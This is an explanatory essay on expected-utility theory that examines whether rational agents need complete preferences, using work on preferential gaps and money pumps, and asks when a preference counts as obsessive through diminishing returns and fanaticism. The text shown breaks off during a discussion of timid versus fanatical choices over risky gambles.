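# Must a rational agent have clear preferences, and can it revise one that has become obsessive?

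## What is a rational agent in expected-utility theory?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Economists often use it to describe or predict behaviour, and in many real situations its predictions fail. Philosophers mostly treat it as a normative theory, an account of how people ought to choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* does the same. Failed predictions do not settle whether the normative theory is correct, since people may choose badly.

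Under the common definition in expected-utility theory, a rational agent has clear preferences, uses expected values to handle uncertainty, and always takes an available action with the best expected outcome. An agent in this literature is anything that can deliberate and act, which usually means a person.

The definition doesn't restrict what the agent may want. A chess player who gives up sleep, friends and savings for the game may fit it. Her family may still call the game an obsession and think she is unreasonable not to curb it. Whether the theory can accommodate their complaint depends on what the definition requires, and each part of the definition is less precise than the mathematics behind it.

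### Preferences and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes preferring one option to another to mean judging it more desirable or more choice-worthy. The basic notion is weak preference, in which the agent judges A to be at least as good as B. If she judges A to be at least as good as B but not the reverse, she strictly prefers A. If she judges each to be at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between the bus and the train has therefore compared them and found them equally good, which is different from having no view about how they compare.

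A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. An operation with a known success rate is a lottery, and so is a ticket that gives a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The prizes can themselves be lotteries, in which case the ordinary laws of probability reduce the combination to a single lottery over the final prizes.

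### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences among lotteries can be described as the pursuit of the highest expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Some textbooks define rationality by axioms of this sort. *Preferences and Utility*, a chapter in an artificial intelligence textbook, does so with a slightly different list and leaves readers to judge whether the technical definition matches their intuitive one.

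"Clear preferences" here means preferences that satisfy the completeness axiom, which requires that, of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, an agent offered two pension funds ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this for every pair of options.

Transitivity requires that an agent who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. The usual defence is that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money through trades she prefers to make. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with C. She swaps C for B, B for A, and A for C, paying a penny each time. She then has C again and three pence less.

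The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains a flaw in this story and then repairs it. An agent who foresees the whole series of offers knows that she would accept the last swap, so at the second offer she is choosing between B and a return to C with three pence gone. She keeps B, having paid one penny for something she prefers to C, and nobody has exploited her. But a different series, in which she starts with A, exploits even the far-sighted agent, who ends up with A minus a penny when she could have had A for nothing. So the argument works, but it needs more care than the popular version.

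Independence requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries not depend on what they have in common. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home, because the chance of staying at home is the same in both.

Independence is the axiom with the most famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn, and a person chooses between $2,400 whichever ticket comes up and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. If tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble, since they will probably get nothing anyway and might as well try for the larger prize.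 But those tickets pay the same under both options, before and after the change, so independence rules out the switch.

A common reply is that the description of the outcomes left something out. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than just getting nothing, because it comes with regret. If the description includes the regret, the two choices no longer share the structure that made them inconsistent. This saves the axiom, but if outcomes can be redescribed freely enough, any pattern of choice counts as consistent and the axioms rule out nothing. To prevent this, one has to say which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about, and that requires a judgement about the content of her preferences that is not in the four axioms.

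The continuity axiom requires that if an agent ranks three outcomes from worst to best, there are some odds at which she finds a gamble between the worst and the best exactly as good as the middle one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who say no chance of death, however small, would be worth ten dollars to them would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, despite the minute risk of being killed. An agent who really did refuse every gamble that risked death for ten dollars would break the axiom, and that is one form an obsession might take.

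### From the axioms to numbers

The theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved runs in both directions. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, an assignment of a number to each outcome, such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. For a lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

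EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

The proof shows how to build the function, and the three holidays can illustrate the method. Suppose the agent ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. Amsterdam gets the number 0 and Cardiff gets 1. By continuity, there is some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she finds exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets the number 3/4. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already suggested this way of measuring desire in 1926.

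Now offer her two lotteries. The first gives a 50% chance of Cardiff and a 50% chance of Amsterdam. The second gives a 60% chance of Bangkok and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. Their expected utilities are

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for the first, and
- 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45 for the second.

She should take the first lottery, even though it leaves her more likely to end up in Amsterdam. The other axioms explain why the sum is the right thing to compute. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so by independence she can replace Bangkok with that chance in the second lottery without making the lottery better or worse. The second lottery then gives her a 45% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, which is worse than the first lottery's 50% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam.

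The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but in real life they seldom are. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a stronger result. If an agent's preferences among acts with uncertain results satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function for her beliefs as well as a utility function for her desires. The idea is that someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize reveals that she thinks heads more likely.

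### Why no utility is large in itself

The numbers 0 and 1 for Amsterdam and Cardiff were arbitrary. They could instead be 1 and 5, and Bangkok, three quarters of the way up, would then get 4. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one. On the new scale the two lotteries have expected utilities of 3 and 2.8, so the agent still prefers the first. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant leaves all the agent's preferences unchanged. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way, with different zeros and degrees of different sizes.

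The relative distances between the outcomes' utilities matter as well as their order, because they represent the odds at which the agent would trade one outcome for a chance of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

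A remark like "winning has a utility of a million for her" therefore means nothing until we know the utilities of other things. The numbers also don't measure how intensely a person feels. Two people may have identical preferences over the three holidays and every lottery among them, even though one would be overjoyed to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. So the chess player's trouble cannot be that the game has too high a utility, since a change of scale could make that number as small as we liked. If anything is excessive, it must be something about what she would give up for chess and at what odds.

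### Two misreadings of "maximising utility"

The "expected values" in the common definition are expected utilities, though the phrase suggests sums of money. The two can rank options differently. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure £100 and a 20% chance of £1,000. The gamble is worth £200 on average. But if her utilities for nothing, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, the gamble's expected utility is 0.8, which is less than the utility of the sure £100.

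An agent who maximises utility need not be selfish. The axioms constrain only the pattern of her preferences, so someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, or who would die to save her child, can satisfy all four. Her utility function then ranks the outcome in which her child lives above the one in which she does, because utility represents what she prefers, which may have nothing to do with her own comfort. The belief that she must be selfish is a more stubborn misreading, encouraged by some definitions that speak of the best outcome "for" the agent and by the habit in economics of building models around self-interested people.

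The theorem establishes that if an agent's preferences fit together in the right way, a suitable utility function exists, and an observer could describe the agent as maximising its expected value. The agent need not multiply probabilities by utilities, or even have heard of expected utility. The preferences come first and the numbers summarise them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves remarked that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes the calculation of expected value come out right. Utility is therefore not a further thing that the agent wants. If going to Cardiff is assigned a utility of 1, that number represents the holidaymaker's preference for going there and is not her reason for going.

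### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something she wants for what it leads to. In expected-utility theory, preferences among outcomes are non-instrumental, while preferences among acts are instrumental. In the umbrella example, the agent doesn't care about carrying an umbrella for its own sake. According to the *Decision Theory* article on Encyclopedia.com, a decision problem is well formed only if acts have value solely as means to consequences and the description of each consequence specifies everything the agent cares about intrinsically.

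That condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because an outcome can include the procedure that led to it. If a mother would rather toss a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat than just hand it to one of them, then fairness matters to her, and "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat". Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of the theory doesn't separate acts from outcomes at all. It treats both as propositions that an agent can find more or less desirable, and doesn't require any of them to be ultimate. The distinction between final and instrumental goals is therefore one we add when describing an agent, and the mathematics doesn't need it.

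An agent usually has several final goals. Its utility function gives one number to each complete outcome, such as a life with a lot of chess and few friends, and does not list the goals separately. How much the agent values chess relative to friendship shows only in how the numbers for such outcomes compare.

The distinction matters most when preferences shift. Suppose the person with the umbrella, whose utilities are 5, 0 and 10, hears a forecast that lowers the chance of rain from 60% to 30%. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7, against 5 for taking it, so her preference between the two acts reverses. Her final goals have not changed. She still likes being dry and dislikes carrying things, and has only learned something about the weather. Decision theorists' standard rule for this kind of learning is conditionalisation, under which an agent who becomes certain of a fact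 adopts the degrees of belief she previously held on the supposition of that fact.

None of the four axioms covers a change in what an agent wants for its own sake, because they apply to a single ranking held at a single time. Someone who ranks Cardiff first and Amsterdam last on Monday, then reverses them on Tuesday, breaks none of the axioms as long as her ranking is coherent on each day. Neither does someone who never changes her mind about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats rationality at a time and rationality over time separately, and arguments about rationality over time need premises beyond the axioms.

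The report's question therefore raises three others. Does rationality require complete preferences, or does completeness only make the mathematics easier? What could "excessive" mean for an agent whose utilities have no absolute size? Could an agent that is perfectly consistent at every moment revise a final goal, and would it ever have a reason to by its own standards?

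## Must a rational agent have clear preferences?

An expected-utility maximiser has complete preferences by definition, because it ranks options by numbers, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. It doesn't follow that a rational agent must be an expected-utility maximiser, and even the theory's founders had doubts about completeness. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can say neither which of two alternatives he prefers nor that they are equally desirable.

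The game theorist Robert Aumann put the doubt more strongly in 1962, calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, flatly denies that rationality requires completeness.

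Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. One is expected to give her 20 more years at 70% quality of life, and the other 15 more years at 90%. She finds the choice difficult because she has no rate of exchange between length of life and health. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5, so the longer life seems better, but this calculation assumes that she has such a rate.

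Some evidence suggests that this difficulty is common. Karni and Vierø describe a 2019 experiment in which the economists Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between a bet and a series of lotteries with the same prizes and varying chances of winning. The subjects could also ask for a 50-50 mixture of the bet and the lottery. About half asked for the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep it, a pattern that fits incomplete preferences.

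Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Completeness then requires only that every comparison would produce a ranking or a tie, so an agent could satisfy it even though nobody has compared every pair of options. Similarly, a calculator doesn't store the answer to every sum but has a procedure for working it out. The patient fails this test because she has made the comparison and still has neither a ranking nor a tie.

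### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. One might doubt that such gaps exist, because a patient choosing between treatments will eventually pick one, and if she does so by tossing a coin, she is arguably indifferent.

Philosophers usually distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences with a test called sweetening. Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot. But she may well find the egg with a dollar no easier to compare with the album than the egg alone, in which case she has a gap. Making the egg option a dollar worse might make no difference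 either.

No utility function can describe her preferences. She has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the egg with a dollar and the album. If "no preference" meant "equal utility", the egg would have the same utility with or without the dollar, but she prefers to have the dollar.

Without the test, the distinction between indifference and a gap would have little practical content. Gustafsson points out that if we took an agent who satisfies all the axioms and relabelled each case of indifference as a gap, she would be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must persist under at least some small worsening of one of the options. Gaps are interesting, and possibly dangerous, because a small loss can leave the agent's comparison of the options unchanged.

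Gaps in preferences also vary in size, and Karni and Vierø measure them in money. Someone offered a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing may prefer the toss to any sure sum below £35, prefer any sure sum above £50 to the toss, and have no settled preference between the toss and the sums in between. Her incompleteness for this lottery is then £15. For an expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less, it is zero, because exactly one sure sum is as good as the toss.

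They distinguish this incompleteness of taste from incompleteness of belief, where a person can't say how a bet on an uncertain event compares with a lottery at known odds. More evidence about the event may narrow a gap in belief, but a gap in taste can remain even when the person knows all the facts. Incompleteness of taste is therefore the kind that bears on what an agent wants for its own sake.

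### A money pump for gaps

An argument that gaps are irrational has to show that they leave the agent worse off by her own standards. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to do this in 1997, and Gustafsson has worked it out in detail.

Suppose the woman owns the egg, and a dealer offers her the album for it. She knows in advance that if she accepts, he will offer the egg back for the album and a dollar. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg less a dollar A-minus. She prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A-minus. So her preferences don't rule out swapping A for B, or swapping B for A-minus. If she makes both swaps, she has paid a dollar for an egg she already owned.

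This money pump is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences, in which the agent prefers every trade she makes. In this one, she could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls the pump "non-forcing" and concedes that it is a poor scheme for the dealer, because he may end up having only traded an album for an egg.

He argues that she is nonetheless irrational to accept the first swap. The two swaps together are irrational because she pays for something she could have kept for free. If her beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then she can no longer keep the egg for free, and a rational agent considers only the options still available, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. So the first swap is irrational. And since the rationality of a choice can't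 depend on what the agent will in fact do later, she should refuse the first swap even if she would go on to keep the album.

The general rule is one of precaution. An agent shouldn't give up an option for the sake of a later choice that might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything she prefers. The rule protects the woman from the dealer's two swaps, but another series of offers exploits it. She starts with the egg again, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

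1. the egg less $1
2. the egg less $2
3. the album
4. the album less $1

If she declines all four offers, she keeps the egg. An agent who looks ahead reasons backward from the fourth offer. There she has a gap between the egg and the album less $1, so she might choose either. Declining the third offer, the album, could therefore leave her with the album less $1, which is worse, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. By the rule of precaution, she would take the album. At the second offer, she would be choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, since declining leads to the album, and again she might choose either. Declining the first offer might therefore leave her with the egg less $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. By the same rule, she accepts the first offer and loses a dollar.

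This pump is forcing, in that each step follows from what Gustafsson takes to be requirements of rationality. His money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so much depends on this one. But the argument relies almost entirely on the rule of precaution, which is odd. The rule requires the woman to pay a dollar to guard against a choice that she will make herself, which is unnecessary if she can rely on herself to turn down the album less $1.

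### A policy for agents with gaps

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied to money pumps for completeness with a policy that makes this self-reliance explicit. The agent never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the dealer's original scheme, a woman who has swapped the egg for the album won't then accept the egg less a dollar, because that is worse than the egg she turned down. In the series of four offers, she ends up with either the egg or the album and never loses a dollar.

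A policy of this sort would not help her if it made her act against her preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could go against her preferences only if it ruled out B, because B is worse than A, and left her with C, which she likes less than B. But then C is also worse than A, by transitivity. Since both options are worse than A, an agent who looked ahead would never have turned A down, and the situation would not arise. It might arise if she didn't know what was coming, but then her ignorance would be to blame for the loss, not the gaps in her preferences.

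An agent with cyclic preferences could also resolve to stop before the trades brought her full circle, but keeping that resolution would mean refusing a trade that she strictly prefers to make. An agent with gaps in her preferences doesn't have this problem, because her policy only decides between options when she prefers neither.

Gustafsson would object that what she turned down earlier is a sunk cost, so once the egg is no longer available on its old terms, it should not affect her choice between the album and the egg less a dollar. He acknowledges that his argument for precaution would fail if a tie-breaking rule could make it irrational to choose otherwise. The dispute therefore depends on whether decision-tree separability holds. That principle is convincing when an agent's present preferences determine what to do, since it would be strange for her to act against them because of an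 option she has lost. When they don't, she has to choose on some other basis, and it is hard to see why her past choices would be a worse one than a coin toss. The money pump gives an agent with preference gaps a good reason to keep track of what she has turned down, but no clear reason to close the gaps.

### Would an agent with gaps want to close them?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, offer a different argument for completeness that doesn't need a dealer. They claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences does better, by its own original preferences, if it commits to a fuller ranking. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that such an agent need not be making a mistake. The subject came up again because Thornley had proposed using these gaps to build artificial agents that people can correct.

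They model an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of two, John and David, who have to share a pizza. Each has his own utilities for the toppings.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

When someone offers to replace John and David's current pizza with another, either of them can veto the trade. The committee therefore prefers one topping to another only if both members do. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee can get stuck with mushroom, even though both members would rather have pepperoni and could have reached it through anchovy.

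The remedy is a contract in which John and David both give up their vetoes. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then receive a single offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time, mushroom a quarter of the time, and pepperoni a quarter of the time. Under the contract, they still get anchovy half the time, but they get pepperoni the other half. John's expected utility rises from 1.75 to 2, and David's from 2.25 to 2.5.

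If three offers in four are pepperoni, the contract leaves David with too little anchovy, and his expected utility falls from 2.375 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a random draw decide, when the two men sign, whether David gives up his veto. If the probability that he gives it up is one third, the chance of anchovy returns to a half, the chance of pepperoni is also a half, and both men gain 0.125 compared with having no contract.

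The trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option, which is the pattern the sweetening test identifies. The committee can choose odds that keep the chance of the third option fixed while moving probability from the worse option to the better one. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps are unstable because the agent has an incentive to remove them.

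They admit that their argument isn't rigorous. John and David are shortsighted when they trade, accepting or refusing each pizza without considering later offers, but farsighted when they sign the contract. Farsighted traders would value a mushroom pizza partly for what they could trade it for, and that value would change as time ran out or as they learned more about the market, so the contract would have to be a policy that allowed for such changes. And if John and David disagreed about which offers were likely, there might be no odds that both would accept.

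The loss comes from the committee's habit of refusing every trade across a gap in its preferences. An agent with such gaps can instead treat these trades as permissible and consider where a series of trades would lead.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, bases a rule for choice on this idea. The agent compares complete plans, discards any that leads to something worse than another available plan would, and picks freely among the rest. Along the way, it also rules out anything worse than an option it had earlier, much as in Thornley's policy. Petersen proves that an agent who follows the rule and looks ahead never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to cases where the agent is uncertain what will happen. If the committee followed this rule and could foresee being offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it wouldn't stay with mushroom, so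 it would gain nothing from a contract.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this only means the agent completes its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied with the example of an agent choosing from A, an improved version A-plus, and B, with a preferential gap between B and each of the others. It will pick A-plus or B. If it picks B, we can't infer that it prefers B to A-plus, since it might pick A-plus if given the same choice again.

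Petersen also imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but that doesn't mean it ever preferred one to the other. The rule allows the agent's choices to narrow somewhat when options turn up that it had never conceived of, though Petersen proves a limit on how far they can narrow.

Wentworth's point is fair if only the agent's choice on a single occasion matters. But a preference is usually understood to cover what an agent would do on other occasions too, and in that sense the gap remains after the mule has eaten.

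### Many utility functions instead of one

Although a single utility function can't describe an agent with gaps, a set of them can. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published a well-known version of this approach in 2004. If U is the set, the agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when

EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every utility function u in U.

When the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the agent has a gap. John and David's table is a set of two functions. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser is the special case in which there is only one function or all of them rank lotteries alike.

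Preferences can be incomplete but far from arbitrary. Suppose someone who cares about money and fulfilment could become a lawyer or a poet. Law scores 8 for money and 3 for fulfilment, while poetry scores 2 and 9. She is sure that money deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, but can't be more exact. At 40%, poetry beats law by 6.2 to 5. At 60%, law beats poetry by 6 to 4.8. So she has a gap in her preferences. Raising law's money score to 8.5 wouldn't close it, because poetry would still win at 40%. Raising it to 12 would, because law would then win at every weight in her range.

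In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) removes completeness from a standard set of axioms for beliefs and tastes. The result is a convex set of expected utilities, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also in the set. So an agent can give up completeness and keep nearly all of the theory's structure, including independence.

### The cost of keeping independence

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) uses an example to show an awkward consequence of keeping independence. A consumer likes having more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has a gap between keeping what she has and each of two trades, one that gives her four apples for two oranges and one that gives her four oranges for two apples. Should she accept a coin toss between the two trades?

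On average the toss gains her one apple and one orange, and she would certainly like one more of each. Suppose her weight for apples lies anywhere between 30% and 70%, with the rest on oranges. At 30%, the trade that gains apples is worth −0.2 and the trade that gains oranges is worth 2.2. At 70%, these values are swapped. The two trades average 1 at every weight, so all her utility functions favour the toss. Yet however the coin lands, she gets a trade she doesn't prefer to what she had.

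Lederman finds this second consideration very plausible and turns it into a principle, Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The principle is hard to deny for complete preferences, because it then means that if every outcome of one lottery is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first lottery is at least as good as the second.

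He then proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when the gaps are rich enough. The proof needs only that the consumer prefers more fruit to less, and that she treats a gamble in one kind of fruit as equal to its average:

- A fair toss between gaining and losing four apples is as good as no change, and so is the same toss with oranges. By independence, an equal chance of each of the four results is also as good as no change.
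- Now improve two of the results. When she loses four apples, give her four oranges as well. When she would have lost four oranges, give her four apples as well. By independence, the improved lottery is better than no change.
- In two of the four results she now gains four oranges, and either loses four apples or keeps them all. Together these are as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. In the other two she gains four apples, and either loses four oranges or keeps them all, which is as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.

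Independence again implies that a toss between those two trades is better than no change. But she does not prefer either trade to no change, which violates Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if she is averse to risk or cares less about each extra apple, and even if she is willing to make some trades between the fruits. It arises only if she has gaps in both directions, as would someone who is unsure of the exchange rate and has no bias towards either fruit.

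Lederman responds with a consistent theory that keeps the gaps and Negative Dominance but gives up independence in its full form. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, would rather give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a job offer with two packages. The first pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The second is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly could sensibly prefer the first package to the coin toss because it is better on average in both respects, but Negative Dominance forbids this if she doesn't prefer the first package to either outcome of the toss taken alone.

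Their diagnosis is that the principle depends only on her overall ranking of the outcomes, not on the reasons behind it. Even when there is a gap between two packages, more money favours one and more holiday favours the other, and those considerations still count when a lottery combines them. This seems right, and it makes the violation of Negative Dominance easier to accept. The violation is still a drawback, since the agent pays for a lottery knowing that she won't prefer the result, which an agent with complete preferences never has to do. Francis and Gustafsson themselves think it far from clear that gaps are rational.

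### Filling a gap

If gaps are permissible, an agent can change her preferences in a way that the theory of complete preferences doesn't allow. The would-be lawyer might think for another month and decide that money deserves 55% of the weight. Law then beats poetry by 5.75 to 5.15. She has gained a preference without losing any. She still has every preference that held across her whole range of weights, such as preferring law if the pay were high enough.

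A wide class of agents can fill every gap in their ranking of options without reversing any existing preference. Petersen cites a result by Bossert and Suzumura that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict preference.

It is less clear whether she ought to. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that a set of utility functions may reflect a person's lack of confidence in her tastes, perhaps because she hasn't had time to think them through. Some gaps in her preferences are surely like that, and more thought will close them. Others may remain however long she thinks, and then she will have decided on any ranking she adopts, not discovered it.

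The chess player might have a gap of either kind between a season of tournaments abroad and a season at home with her friends. If she decides to stay at home, she settles an open question without going against any of her preferences. But if she already prefers the tournaments, every way of completing her preferences ranks them above the season at home, and she can put her friends first only by giving up that preference.

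## When does a preference count as obsessive?

The four axioms set no limit on how much an agent may want something. If a stamp collector cares only about how many stamps she owns, and her utility equals that number, her preferences satisfy all four axioms, as any expected-utility maximiser's do. She would give up her house, her health and all her friends for one more stamp and still count as rational under the theory.

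Someone who calls this collector obsessed is therefore using a standard from outside the theory, which might be her family's, a doctor's or her own. Since her utilities have no absolute size, the obsession has to show in her trade-offs. We can ask how much of everything else she would give up for a little more of what she favours, what risks she would run for it, and whether anything could compensate her for losing some of it. People who complain about an obsession may mean any of these three different things.

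### Diminishing returns

A less extreme collector has ten free hours a week to divide between stamps and everything else. Let x be the hours she spends on stamps and w the weight she gives them. If each hour is worth as much to her as the one before, her utility is

wx + (10 − x).

For every hour she moves to stamps, she gains w and loses 1, so she should spend all ten hours on stamps if w is above 1 and none if it is below 1.

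Most people's wants don't behave like this. The first hour with the album is a pleasure, and by the ninth she would quite like to see a friend. Economists call this diminishing returns, or diminishing marginal utility, and square roots are a simple way to represent it:

w√x + √(10 − x).

The first hour of stamps now adds w to her utility and the second only about 0.41w. She does best by moving time to stamps until another minute there adds as much utility as another minute elsewhere. That happens when w/√x = 1/√(10 − x), which gives x = 10w²/(1 + w²).

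| Weight on stamps (w) | Hours on stamps, constant returns | Hours on stamps, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 4.95 |
| 1.01 | 10 | 5.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

With constant returns, a tiny change in the weight she gives stamps takes her from spending no time on them to spending all of it on them. With diminishing returns, the same change shifts her time on stamps by about six minutes, and even at a weight of 10 she keeps a few minutes for everything else.

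A want can also be fully satisfied, which economists call satiation. If only the first four hours of stamps are worth anything to her, and each is worth more than an hour of other things, she will spend exactly four hours on stamps, however large w is. So a heavy weight on one goal doesn't by itself make it crowd out her other goals.

The hours a collector spends on her album also don't show how firm her preference is. With constant returns, a collector whose weight is 1.01 and one whose weight is 1,000 spend identical weeks, so someone who only counted hours would call them equally obsessed. But if a visit from an old friend made other activities twice as valuable, the first collector would put her album away and the second would not.

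The axioms don't require diminishing returns. Diminishing returns are common in human wants, but some wants grow with indulgence, at least for a while.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

The shape of a utility function also determines which risks an agent will take. A collector whose utility is the number of stamps she owns would give up a sure 100 stamps for a 51% chance of 200. If her utility is the square root of that number, she would refuse, because the sure 100 stamps have a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of only about 7.2 (0.51 × 14.1).

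Now suppose she can have 1,000 units of whatever she cares about for certain, or a one-in-a-million chance of 2 billion units. If her utility is linear, the sure thing is worth 1,000 and the gamble 2,000, so she should gamble, although she will almost certainly get nothing. But suppose her utility for x units is 1 − exp(−x/1000), which keeps rising towards 1 and never reaches it. The sure thing is then worth 0.632 and the gamble about 0.000001. A bigger prize wouldn't make the gamble worth taking, because no prize has a utility as high as 1.

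Diminishing returns alone don't protect her from such gambles, because utility can rise ever more slowly and still have no upper limit (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*). With square-root utility, for example, she would turn down the chance of 2 billion but accept the same odds of anything over a million billion.

Philosophers call a ranking of gambles fanatical if, for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, it ranks that chance of some finite prize above the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same property recklessness. For an expected-utility maximiser, fanaticism amounts to having no upper limit on utility. If getting nothing has utility zero and the probability of winning is p, the prize must have more than 1/p times the utility of the sure good, and with unbounded utility there is always such a prize.

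Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes someone with $2,000 to donate. She can buy bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Maximising expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Philosophers in this debate are mostly asking which option is better, not what an agent happens to want. But if an agent's preferences match a fanatical ranking, everything she does can depend on one remote possibility, and that can fairly be called a kind of obsession.

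### Should a rational agent be fanatical?

Fanaticism is harder to dismiss as absurd once one looks at the alternatives. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life at all.

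To avoid ending up there, she has to refuse one of the swaps, however much it would add to the prize, or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call the refusal timid. The agent with the bounded utility function above is timid in this sense because she won't exchange a sure 10,000 units for a 99.99% chance of any larger amount.

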